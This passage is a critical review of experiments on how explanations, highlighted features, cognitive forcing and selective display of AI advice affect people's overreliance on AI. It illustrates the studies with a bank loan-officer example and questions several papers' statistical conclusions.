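The p-values overstate the evidence because the researchers treated the 12 estimates from each person as independent. If the correlation between one person's results were 0.2, the gain over SHAP alone could be anything from zero to about two points.

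The design also limits what a bank can conclude. The full table stayed on the screen, so the experiment tested the effect of highlighting some information, not of hiding the rest. It also had no group that saw random highlights.

Second, people could not judge the disguised features for themselves. A highlight on Feature Y showed them that the AI had information they lacked, which gave them a reason to move towards its prediction but no way to check it. The experiment did not test the benefit of a highlight that people can check, as when an officer sees a highlight on an overlooked debt and opens the file to find out whether the debt is real.

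Third, a price estimate is not simply right or wrong, so the experiment can't give a rate of overreliance. People's error could fall because they followed the AI more closely or because they chose better when to follow it. The first explanation seems unlikely, since the final estimates of people with highlights were on average further from the AI's predictions (30% of the house price) than those of people with SHAP alone (21%), although a few extreme estimates inflate the 30%. A clearer test would separate the houses where the AI was closer to the true price than the person's first estimate from those where it was further away. People with good judgment would move towards the AI in the first group and keep their first estimate in the second.

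Guo and colleagues also checked their measure against existing data on 1,088 people who made predictions in four tasks before and after seeing an AI's confidence score. The table compares the value the AI could have added for an ideal reader with how much people's squared error actually fell.

| Task | Complementary value of the AI | Fall in people's error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
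| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

The researchers conclude that complementary value predicts improvement. This holds for the top two tasks but not the bottom two, and four tasks are too few to settle the question. People also gained much less than the AI could have provided, so knowing what information they lack is only part of the problem.

### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

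The contrastive explanations developed by Buçinca and colleagues can address misunderstandings as well as neglect, because they compare the AI's choice with the choice that a second model predicts an average person would make. A language model describes the differences and adds common-sense knowledge that connects them. Officers who interpret missed payments in the wrong direction would see an explanation of that point, whereas the complementary value of missed payments would be zero.

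The researchers were interested in both how people decide with the AI and whether they learn from it. They cite work by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues on accountants who had used a fixed-asset management system for years, and whose loss of skill became apparent only when the system was discontinued. They also cite an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which advice with explanations did not improve people's own decisions, even though the explanations contained facts they could have learned.

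In the experiment, 628 people worked on an exercise-recommendation task under one of five conditions:

- They had no AI.
- They saw the AI's advice with an ordinary explanation, which listed everything in favour of it.
- They saw a contrast between the advice and the choice that the model predicted an average person would make.
- They saw a contrast between the advice and an alternative picked at random.
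- They made their own choice first and then saw a contrast between it and the advice.

People who saw explanations contrasting the AI's choice with the one they were predicted to make improved their unaided skill significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were about as accurate. Buçinca and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration that the content of explanations affects how much people's skills improve.

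The evidence that the prediction mattered is weaker. People learned more from the contrast with the predicted choice than from the contrast with a random one, but the difference was only marginally significant. Some of the benefit may therefore come from comparing any two options. The group shown a random alternative is a control for which contrast is presented, just as a group shown a random subset would be a control for which information is highlighted. Most experiments on focused explanations lack such a control.

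People felt more competent and more in control when the system predicted their choice than when it asked for it, and the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or learning. A bank could therefore address a common misconception without making officers enter a decision twice. However, the system predicted what an average person would choose, and an experienced officer may make quite different mistakes. The experiment also measured learning only over a short period.

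Better skills can improve decisions even if the explanation doesn't change how people treat advice. In the loan example, officers without an explanation are right 75% of the time on their own and 78% with the AI's advice. If training raised their own accuracy to 80% and they treated advice as before, team accuracy would rise to 81% and overreliance would fall from 50% to 47%. These benefits would take time to appear, so a trial that measured only decisions made while the explanation was on the screen could miss them.

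### What people learn from a wrong explanation

If people learn from explanations, they may also learn things that are false. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 people who classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone classified six buildings alone, then 12 in the main round, then another six alone. In the main round, some people had no AI, some had only its advice, and some had the advice with a correct or incorrect explanation of up to three sentences. The advice was always right, but the incorrect explanations attributed features visible in the photograph to the wrong style.

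| | First test, alone | Main task | Final test, alone | Change between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points |
| Advice only | 51.6% | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points |
| Advice with correct explanations | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points |
| Advice with incorrect explanations | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points |

The final test does not establish that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task, although Spitzer and colleagues say so in their abstract. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored 9 points lower than those who had seen correct ones (p = 0.085) and 2 points lower than those who had seen advice alone (p = 0.356). The researchers accept in their results section that the data do not support their hypothesis. In the earlier version of the paper, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) had counted the same p-value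 of 0.085 as support.

Most of the 9-point gap existed at the first test, when the group with correct explanations was already almost 7 points ahead. The two groups then improved by nearly the same amount. People also learned as much from advice alone as from advice with correct explanations, presumably because they could learn well from 12 correctly labelled photographs without explanations.

The experiment was too small to show that wrong explanations are harmless. It had only 40 people per group and six photographs in the final test, so the true effect of wrong explanations compared with advice alone could be anything from a 13-point loss to a 9-point gain.

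The better evidence of harm comes from the descriptions of each style that people wrote at the end, which a language model graded for accuracy. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for people who had seen only the advice (p = 0.046). They could recognise the buildings about as well, but were worse at explaining how. This could matter to a loan officer who has to tell an applicant why the bank refused the loan.

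The main task also shows that people paid some attention to the content of the explanations. All the advice was right, so every mistake came from rejecting it. People rejected 14.0% of the advice when its explanation was wrong and 7.5% when its explanation was correct (p = 0.021). If just seeing an explanation had persuaded them, the two figures should have been about the same. But without any wrong advice, the experiment can't show whether a wrong explanation would have warned people of a wrong recommendation.

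### What readers assume about missing factors

An explanation can also mislead when everything in it is true. A person who sees only some of the facts has to guess the rest, and the guess depends on whether they ask why they were shown those facts. Guo and Spiess (2026) model this problem mathematically in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. In their model, an algorithm gives no advice and only picks a few features of a case to show. A sophisticated reader knows the rule for choosing the features and draws conclusions from what is missing, while a naive reader ignores how the features were chosen and assumes that everything else is as usual.

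One of their examples translates easily into loan files. Suppose an applicant has either no missed payments or one, and either no debt or $9,000 of it, and all four combinations are equally common. The display has room for one fact:

| Applicant | Fact shown |
|---|---|
| No missed payments, no debt | No debt |
| No missed payments, $9,000 debt | No missed payments |
| One missed payment, no debt | One missed payment |
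| One missed payment, $9,000 debt | $9,000 debt |

Officers who know this rule can work out the whole file from a single fact, but officers unaware of it see "no missed payments" and assume an average debt of $4,500 when the applicant owes $9,000. These officers would do much better with a display that always showed the debt. Guo and Spiess prove that the loss from giving naive readers a display designed for sophisticated ones can be arbitrarily large.

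Ordinary focused explanations raise the same issue, although no bank would choose such a contrived rule. If the display shows only missed payments and debt, an officer may assume that the applicant's savings are average, or that the bank has no information about them. If the display also said that it lists every factor worth at least five points, the officer would know that savings made little difference.

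Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, because sophisticated readers do at least as well as naive ones with the same display, and the best display is much easier to calculate. If the list is short, a computer can try every possible selection for a naive reader. Designing for a sophisticated reader is NP-hard even if the display shows only one feature, which means no known method can solve all large cases in a reasonable time.

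They also ran a simulation with survey data on 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. A simulated naive reader saw some of each home's 43 features and estimated its price and remaining features. The loss combines the errors in the price and feature estimates and equals 1 when the reader sees no features.

| What the simulated reader saw | Loss |
|---|---|
| The same ten features for every home | 0.385 |
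| The ten most unusual features of each home | 0.460 |
| Ten features chosen for each home using its true price | 0.160 |
| All 43 features | 0.236 |

Ten well-chosen features beat the full list in a simulation with no human participants, so the result is not evidence that people decide better with less information. The simulated reader could handle 43 features as easily as ten. With the full list, its only error came from the part of the price that the features cannot predict. The algorithm did better because it knew the price and could choose features that moved the reader's estimate towards it. For example, it could leave out the kitchen when an expensive home had an ordinary one. In this model, an algorithm that knew only the features could not be expected to beat the full list.

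A bank does not know which applicants will default, so it can't choose factors in this way. It could choose them based on its model's prediction, but when the prediction was wrong, the selection would push the officer towards the same mistake. Only one rule in the simulation adapted to each home without using its price. It showed the home's most unusual features, and it did worse than showing the same ten features every time.

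## How many factors and how much of the explanation to show

Unlike a simulated reader, a loan officer can absorb only a limited amount of information, so a shorter display might improve decisions for that reason alone. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, compared models with two and eight features in four experiments with 3,800 people. Among people who had a model, those who saw eight features with their weights estimated prices worst. But showing only two features did not help people notice the model's large mistakes. They noticed these mistakes more often when they saw no weights.

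### Two features or eight

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone saw the same eight features of each flat, including floor area, distance from the subway and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Four groups also saw a price from a model, and a fifth group had no model. The model multiplied each feature it used by a fixed weight and added up the results. One version used all eight features, and the other used only bathrooms and floor area. For each version, one group saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and one did not. The researchers chose ordinary flats for which both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so that only the presentation differed.

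After some practice, people with a model guessed what it would predict for each new flat, then saw the model's prediction and estimated the price themselves. On the ten ordinary flats, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow their model more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights (p = 0.5), although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. In every group, people who adjusted the model's predictions were less accurate on average than the model.

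People who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's output. Their own price estimates also differed most from the model's, and they made the largest errors of any group given a model (p = 0.007). The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, but they found it again in a second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high. The number of weights may not be the only cause, because the eight-feature model subtracted money for each additional room to correct for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and people may have mistaken this for a fault.

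The experiment compared two models, but a bank usually has one and must decide how much of it to show. In the experiment, the two visible weights accounted for the whole price. If a bank hid six of eight bars, the remaining two would not add up to the estimated risk, so officers might find the model harder to predict than participants did.

### How visible weights hid a mistake

The last two flats in each session were unusual. One was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced both too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The invented flat's second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price.

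People who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price of the invented flat than people who did not (p = 0.003), and the second experiment confirmed this. Their estimates for the real flat were also less accurate, and people with no model estimated its price more accurately than people with one. Showing the weights therefore did more harm than ordinary deference would have, because deference would at least have brought people closer to the model on the ordinary flats, where it was worth following.

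This is surprising because the weight that caused the mistake was on the screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who knew the weights could guess the model's inflated price and may have anchored on that guess. Their guess was still visible when they gave their estimate. The weights may also have overloaded them with information, so that they overlooked the odd layout.

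Two further experiments tested these ideas. In the third, people estimated the prices of all 12 flats before they knew there would be a model, and then revised their estimates. Seeing the model's weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model without first guessing its output. Seeing the weights again kept people closer to the model's inflated prices for two invented flats (p < 0.001 for each), so anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation. Some participants also saw a red warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which moved their estimates away from the inflated prices. Among them, seeing the weights made no significant difference.

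The researchers see this as support for information overload, but two weights are not much information, and in the earlier experiments the number of features had little effect on how well people noticed mistakes. The weights may instead have drawn attention to bathrooms and floor area and away from the number of bedrooms, which people had to consider to spot the mistake.

The two-feature model did not use the number of bedrooms, so an explanation selected from its weights could not have included it. The warning could mention the bedrooms because the researchers had designed the flats and knew what was wrong with them. They suggest designers could train a second model to flag unusual cases, but they did not test one. Such a model would also flag some cases where the advice was right.

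### A few seconds per explanation

A designer can't assume that people read everything on the screen. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who judged whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out. Each person judged 15 students, first alone and then again with advice from an AI that was right about 11 of them. Some saw only the advice. Others also saw the importance of each feature, shown as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or text.

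In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the advice and explanation before deciding. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations, and 87% of those who saw that explanation did not follow it. The 87% figure probably exaggerates how little people read, because that case was the easiest of the set and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Across all cases, people took about half as long over their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

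That is a sensible way to save time, but it makes people less likely to notice a mistake that they share with the AI.

Compared with advice alone, people also took 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times as long with bar charts and 4 times as long with text. When the AI's answer differed from their first one, their odds of switching to it were 4.9 times as high with bar charts and 6.5 times as high with text, but highlights had no significant effect on those odds.

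More time did not reliably bring better judgment. The table shows how often people switched when the AI disagreed with them.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Text, people with no experience of AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, people with experience of AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, people with experience of AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

People with no experience of AI found the text persuasive whether or not the advice was right. Experienced people who saw bar charts switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong. These subgroups are small, and Spillner and colleagues did not test the differences between them statistically.

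The comparison between formats has another weakness. The researchers first ran the groups with no explanation and with highlights, using advice fixed in advance, and later ran the groups with bar charts and text, using a real model and SHAP scores. Some of the apparent effect of format may therefore come from differences between the two rounds. The estimates are also very imprecise, and text could increase the odds of switching anywhere from twofold to more than twentyfold.

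### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* argues that people may skip explanations because checking takes effort. In this account, a person can accept the AI's advice, use the explanation to check it, or solve the problem alone, and will tend to choose the option with the best return for the effort.

Suppose a right answer is worth up to ten minutes of effort to someone, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its advice is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 minutes. Solving the problem takes three minutes, so doing that is worth 10 − 3 = 7 if the person gets it right. If the person can check the explanation in half a minute, checking it and solving the problem only when the check fails is worth 10 − 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = 8.9.

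| | Accept the advice | Solve it alone | Check in half a minute | Check in two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem that takes half a minute | 8.0 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 7.9 |
| Problem that takes three minutes | 8.0 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 7.4 |

Solving the easy problem alone is best, with or without an explanation. For the hard problem, a person should check the explanation if that is quick, and accept the advice if checking takes two minutes or there is no explanation.

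In general, if a is the AI's accuracy, v the value of a right answer and s the effort of solving the problem, checking is better than accepting when it takes less effort than (1 − a) × (v − s). For the hard problem, this limit is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 minutes. If the AI were 95% accurate, the limit would fall to 21 seconds, and even the half-minute check would no longer be worthwhile. So people who check a display while the AI makes many errors might stop reading it once the AI improves.

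Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was right about 80% of the time, close to the accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. The main explanation highlighted the AI's route on the maze. When the advice was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

#### Study 1: harder mazes

The first study used easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) and hard (50 × 50) mazes. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong advice in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. Highlighted routes reduced overreliance in the hard mazes but had no clear effect in the easy or medium ones.

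The researchers conclude that explanations help when a task is hard. The study shows that explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes, but it doesn't show that they helped less in easy ones. The estimated reduction was 1.7 in the hard mazes and 0.2 in the easy ones, on the statistical model's scale, where zero means no effect. The interval for the easy mazes runs from −1.7 to 2.2, so it includes the 1.7 estimated for the hard mazes.

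#### Studies 2 and 3: easier and harder explanations

In the second study, some people got the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", instead of a highlighted line. The list contained the whole route, but people had to trace it on the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong advice than people with highlighted routes, in both medium and hard mazes, and did no better than people without an explanation.

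This is good evidence that the effort of using an explanation matters, even when its content stays the same. It is also evidence against the idea that any explanation makes advice more credible, because the written routes did not noticeably increase overreliance either. However, the researchers recruited the people with written routes separately and compared them with people from the first study, so differences between the two groups may have contributed to the result.

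The third study made the mistakes even more obvious in the hard mazes. One display stopped the highlighted route where it hit a wall, and another showed the rest of the route in blue. Nobody who saw the blue routes accepted any wrong advice. But only 15 people saw them, and each received just three wrong recommendations, so the true rate of overreliance could still be as high as about 9%, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions.

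An ordinary AI could not offer these two displays. A program that can detect where its route crosses a wall can also detect that the route is invalid, so it could look for another exit instead of giving the wrong advice. The results with the blue route measure how well people can do when someone else has already found the error for them.

#### Studies 4 and 5: rewards and preferences

In the fourth study, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they solved correctly. They accepted wrong advice less often when the bonus was higher, as the account predicts. Highlighted routes, which made the advice easier to check, again reduced overreliance, and their estimated effect was more than twice that of the larger bonus (2.5 against 0.9 on the model's scale).

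The last study measured how many credits 76 people would give up for an explanation. They chose repeatedly between solving a maze with advice alone for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The lower amount changed after each choice until it approached the point where they had no preference. People gave up about 17 credits more for highlighted routes in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighted routes than for written ones.

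These choices show that people value saving effort, which fits the account. But people may not have used the explanations to look for errors, because a highlighted route is just as convenient for someone who wants to follow the AI without thinking.

### Showing part of an explanation

If people don't check AI advice because checking takes effort, showing them only part of an explanation could make them more or less likely to check. They would have less to read, but they might have to work out the missing part themselves. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong and colleagues tested this by giving people no explanation, a partial one or a full one, with 264 participants solving shortest-path problems and 210 correcting text. The partial explanation was a form of cognitive forcing, meant to make people think before they accepted the advice.

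Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Either the missing part prompted some people to think or the visible part helped them check, but the benefit did not make up for what the researchers had left out. If people can check a full explanation, hiding part of it is unlikely to help them catch more errors.

De Jong later added that people engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. Filling in the missing part was therefore hardest for people when they were least confident. The benefit also depended on how much people enjoyed thinking hard. These findings come from single sessions, so people might respond differently to partial explanations after hundreds of cases.

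The result does not settle whether focused explanations work, because cutting an explanation short is different from selecting the factors that decide the case. Suppose an AI recommends route A as the shortest, but route B is shorter. Both start with the same four-minute stretch:

| | First stretch | Second stretch | Third stretch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, recommended | 4 | 5 | 8 | 17 minutes |
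| Route B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 minutes |

A display that stops after two stretches shows 9 minutes for A and 10 for B, which makes the wrong advice look right. A display that omits only the shared first stretch shows 13 minutes for A and 12 for B, which exposes the error. Both displays show four of the six numbers, but they differ in whether the missing numbers could change the comparison.

For the same reason, an experiment that hides part of an explanation provides little evidence about a loan display that shows only the factors that could reverse a refusal.

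### Answers that people can verify

Even a complete explanation may not let people check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's advice. Fok and Weld compare tasks where explanations allow this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions can be very slow to find but are quick to check. For example, a person can quickly check whether a highlighted route out of a large maze crosses a wall, even though finding a route would take a long time.

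They point out that the explanation need not describe how the AI reached its answer. If the AI had found the exit by some other method and drawn the route afterwards, people could use the route to check the answer just as well. An accurate list of a model's weights, however, may show how it reached a decision without showing whether the decision is right.

The same kind of display can let people verify one answer but not another. If an AI gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights that fact in a trusted source, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it labels a film review positive and highlights the praise, the reader must still check the rest of the review for criticism.

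Fok and Weld list 29 earlier results. In five, they judge that the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. In the other 24, either the pair did not outperform both, or the explanation had no clear benefit beyond that of advice and confidence scores. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. A stronger test would have other people rate, before anyone runs the trial, how easily an explanation can be checked.

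The argument is also narrower than it may seem. The filtered highlights in the film-review experiment reduced overreliance even though no coloured word could prove that a review was positive. Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree and that making it easier may be enough. The filter may have made it easier to notice when the review conflicted with the advice.

#### Partial routes and shortest routes

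How much of an explanation to show depends on what the person has to decide. For mazes, Fok and Weld suggest that highlighting 90% of a route could be enough to help, because the person has only the last stretch left to find. This is plausible, and the benefit of partial explanations in the shortest-path experiment supports it. But if the AI's mistake is equally likely to be anywhere on the route, it will fall outside the highlighted part in one wrong route out of ten, and a person who checks only the highlighted part will accept that route.

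Suppose a maze has three exits and a person must say which is nearest. A valid route to one exit proves that people can reach it, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that showing only this route would not help people enough, but showing the shortest route to each exit would. They did not test this. If they are right, a display focused on the AI's choice would leave out the information people need to question that choice.

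A flaw in an explanation can also mislead people. In the maze studies, a route through a wall always meant the answer was wrong, and every right answer came with a valid route. Other systems may give a right answer for a bad reason. People who notice the bad reason may then reject the answer or have to solve the problem from scratch.

#### The loan decision

A loan officer can't check the AI's advice by following the route, because default depends on events that haven't happened yet, such as losing a job. Fok and Weld describe two borrowers with identical applications, for whom the AI gives the same advice. One later defaults and the other repays. By the usual definition, an officer who follows the advice both times relies on it correctly once and overrelies once, although the two cases were identical when the officer decided.

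This limits what any explanation can achieve. Suppose 100 loan applicants each have an accurately estimated 58% risk of default. If officers follow the advice and refuse them all, they are right about the 58 who would have defaulted and wrong about the 42 who would have repaid. Suppose an explanation then makes officers hesitate, and they grant half of the loans without knowing anything more about the applicants. On average, they refuse 29 who would have defaulted and grant loans to 21 who would have repaid, so 50 decisions are right instead of 58. Overreliance has fallen from 100% to 50%, but so has the share of correct advice that officers follow.

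Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reliance by what people could have expected at the time, which means officers should follow the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than they are. To apply this standard, a bank would need to know how accurate its officers and its AI are on different kinds of case. In a randomised trial, it can still compare the shares of right and wrong advice followed, because bad luck with borrowers should affect all the arms about equally. But it should not expect any display to bring overreliance close to zero, as the blue routes did.

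Officers can still verify the facts behind the advice, for example by calling the other bank about the missed payments. Whether the call is worth making depends on how often such records are wrong. If one record in 50 contains a mistake that would reverse the decision and each call takes ten minutes, officers would spend 500 minutes on calls for every refusal they correct.

A focused explanation that lists only the missed payments and the debt can save the officer a call to the applicant's employer, which is less likely to change the outcome.

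## When to show advice and explanations

An officer who accepts advice without looking at the display will not catch errors, even if the display is quick to check. A designer can change when people see an explanation as well as what it contains. Making people think before they can accept any advice has reduced overreliance, but it has also led them to use less of the right advice. A designer can also show advice only when it is likely to help, or change the explanation when someone trusts the AI too little or too much.

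### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues tested three cognitive forcing designs with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal. From lists of about ten options, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove and listed four replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

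With the two ordinary designs, people saw the advice and explanation at once, and one design added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The forcing designs used the same explanation but delayed it:

- **On demand:** people saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** people gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and could change their mind.
- **Wait:** people saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image.

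| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient found when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient found in all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance (p = 0.003), but people with no AI still did much better than people with forcing on the questions where the AI was wrong. Forcing also did not significantly improve accuracy over all the questions. The AI was right on nine of every 12 questions, so we can infer from the table that people followed about 72% of the right advice with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing. Forcing made people more suspicious of all advice, but it reduced how often they followed wrong advice by more, so they also seem to have become somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong.

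The experiment doesn't show that people used the explanations to do this. In the on-demand design, people who never clicked the button didn't see the advice, so it couldn't mislead them. People who had formed their own view during the wait may have stuck to it. A group with forcing and advice but no explanation would have helped to settle the question. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a bank can't tell from this experiment which one to choose.

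According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted them slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but both differences could be due to chance. They found the task about equally difficult with and without forcing. The claim rests mostly on correlations, which show that people who trusted and liked a system less did better when its advice was wrong. That could happen with any design, because people who notice errors have a reason to lose trust.

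Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants how much they enjoyed thinking hard, which psychologists call need for cognition, and split them in half by their answers. Among those who enjoyed it more, forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% (p = 0.004). In the other half, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who enjoy thinking and could widen the gap between them and others.

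The evidence that the halves differed is weaker than this suggests. Falls of 20 and 13 points are not far apart, and the researchers tested each half separately instead of testing whether the falls differed. When the advice was wrong, both halves found the right ingredient significantly more often with forcing (29% against 8% in one half and 26% against 9% in the other). The gap is clearer for the complete decision, which also required the best replacement. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on that decision from 2% to 11% among people who enjoyed thinking and from 3% to 6% among the rest. Only the people who enjoyed thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones.

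### Asking about the AI's assumptions

A delay gives people time to think but no guidance on what to think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used specific questions instead. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. For each task, participants saw an AI's step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps, and the mistake carried over into the draft.

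Before they gave their final verdict and written feedback, participants did one of the following:

- They picked a step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed, either by choosing from suggested answers or in their own words.
- They picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- They answered both questions.
- They clicked "Proceed" without answering either.

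People asked about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the researchers conclude that this question reduced overreliance most effectively. But its advantage was significant only over the what-if question (p = 0.008), which had the highest overreliance, and not over having no question. The experiment is therefore better evidence for choosing the assumptions question over the what-if question than for adding a question at all.

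A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, is harder to interpret. It puts accuracy at 33% with the assumptions question, 42% with both questions, 52% with neither and 58% with the what-if question, the exact reverse of the order in the raw data. It also puts accuracy higher on the faulty plans than on the sound ones, again the opposite of the raw data. The researchers may have accidentally modelled mistakes instead of correct answers. If so, adjusted accuracy would be higher with the assumptions question than with no question, but the paper gives two conflicting p-values for that comparison (0.002 and 0.33).

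The extra work did not seem to bother people much, as ratings of mental effort, time pressure and frustration did not differ significantly between the four groups. People rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question. One participant said identifying assumptions gave their checking more structure, and another said the what-if question interrupted their thinking.

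A loan officer could similarly ask what the model assumes about the missed payments. One assumption might be that they belong to this applicant, which the officer can check. A language model wrote the suggested answers for each step, and these may have given people ideas as well as time to think. An officer choosing from a list that left out the borrower's identity might therefore never consider that the missed payments were someone else's.

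### Showing advice only where it helps

A forced pause or question costs time in every case, including those where the officer would have decided correctly anyway. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, published in September 2026, developed a rule for deciding case by case whether to show any support. For a case x, let r₀(x) be the probability that an average person decides wrongly without support, and r₁(x) the probability that they decide wrongly with it. The value of showing support is

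value(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

A designer should show support only where this value is positive. If there is a budget, for example because each piece of support costs money, the designer should start with the highest-value cases and stop when the budget runs out. The designer therefore shows support where its value is above a threshold, which is zero when the budget covers every case with a positive value and higher when it doesn't. The researchers prove that no other rule leads to fewer expected errors within the same budget.

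Suppose that four kinds of loan file are equally common:

| Kind of file | Risk of error without advice | Risk of error with advice | Value of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several debts | 40% | 16% | +24 points |
| Irregular income | 25% | 13% | +12 points |
| Steady salary | 10% | 14% | −4 points |
| New business | 45% | 57% | −12 points |

Officers get 30% of cases wrong if they never see advice and 25% if they always see it. They get 21% wrong if they see it only on files with several debts and files with irregular income. If the bank has the budget to show advice on only a quarter of the files, it should choose those with several debts, and officers would then get 24% of all cases wrong.

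The rule differs from showing advice on the hardest cases. Files on new businesses are the hardest in the table, but advice makes decisions on them worse, and showing advice only on those files would raise the overall error rate to 33%. Bansal and colleagues used uncertainty to decide how many answers to explain, but uncertainty measures how hard a case is rather than whether support will help.

#### Estimating the value

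The two risks are difficult to estimate because nobody can decide the same case for the first time both with and without advice. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore need decisions from two comparable groups of people on the same cases, one with support and one without. From these they estimate

r(x) = Σ P(answer y is right) × P(a person errs when y is right)

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and they calculate it separately for each group. Dividing the risk by answer is useful because support can affect some mistakes differently from others. For example, advice might help officers recognise future defaulters but also lead them to refuse more applicants who would have repaid. A bank would have trouble dividing the risk this way because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

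Errors in the estimates can make the rule worse than showing nothing. Compared with never showing support, the rule can raise the error rate by at most √b × e − b × t, where b is the share of cases in which people see support, e is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated value, and t is the threshold. For example, with support in a quarter of cases, a typical error of 10 points and a threshold of 5 points, the rule can raise the error rate by at most 0.5 × 10 − 0.25 × 5 = 3.75 points.

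The researchers first tried the rule on decisions that people had made in earlier studies. When classifying emails as fraudulent or legitimate, people were right about 79% of the time without support and 76% with it. Under the rule, accuracy rose to about 81% with a budget of 30%, but fell slightly below 79% with large budgets. When people identified objects in blurred photographs, support helped almost everywhere, raising accuracy from 77% to 85%, and the rule raised it to 86% at most.

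#### Two studies with new participants

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two user studies with 545 people, who each judged 20 photographs or 20 emails without learning whether they were right. The support for the photographs, which had 16 possible answers, was a set of likely answers built to include the right one about 95% of the time. The support for the emails was the AI's prediction. Half of the participants could request support, up to a limit of either 6 or 14 items. The learned policy determined when the other half saw it, within the same limits.

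| | People requested support | Policy chose when to show it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: accuracy | 77% | 80% | 0.025 |
| Photographs: support followed | 93% | 91% | 0.084 |
| Emails: accuracy | 83% | 82% | 0.762 |
| Emails: support followed | 96% | 85% | < 0.001 |

On photographs, the policy improved accuracy by three percentage points. On emails it made no significant difference, and people followed the support less often when they had not asked for it. To see how much this mattered, the researchers replaced people's answers with the AI's prediction wherever the policy had shown it. This would have raised accuracy on emails from 82% to 85% (p = 0.004).

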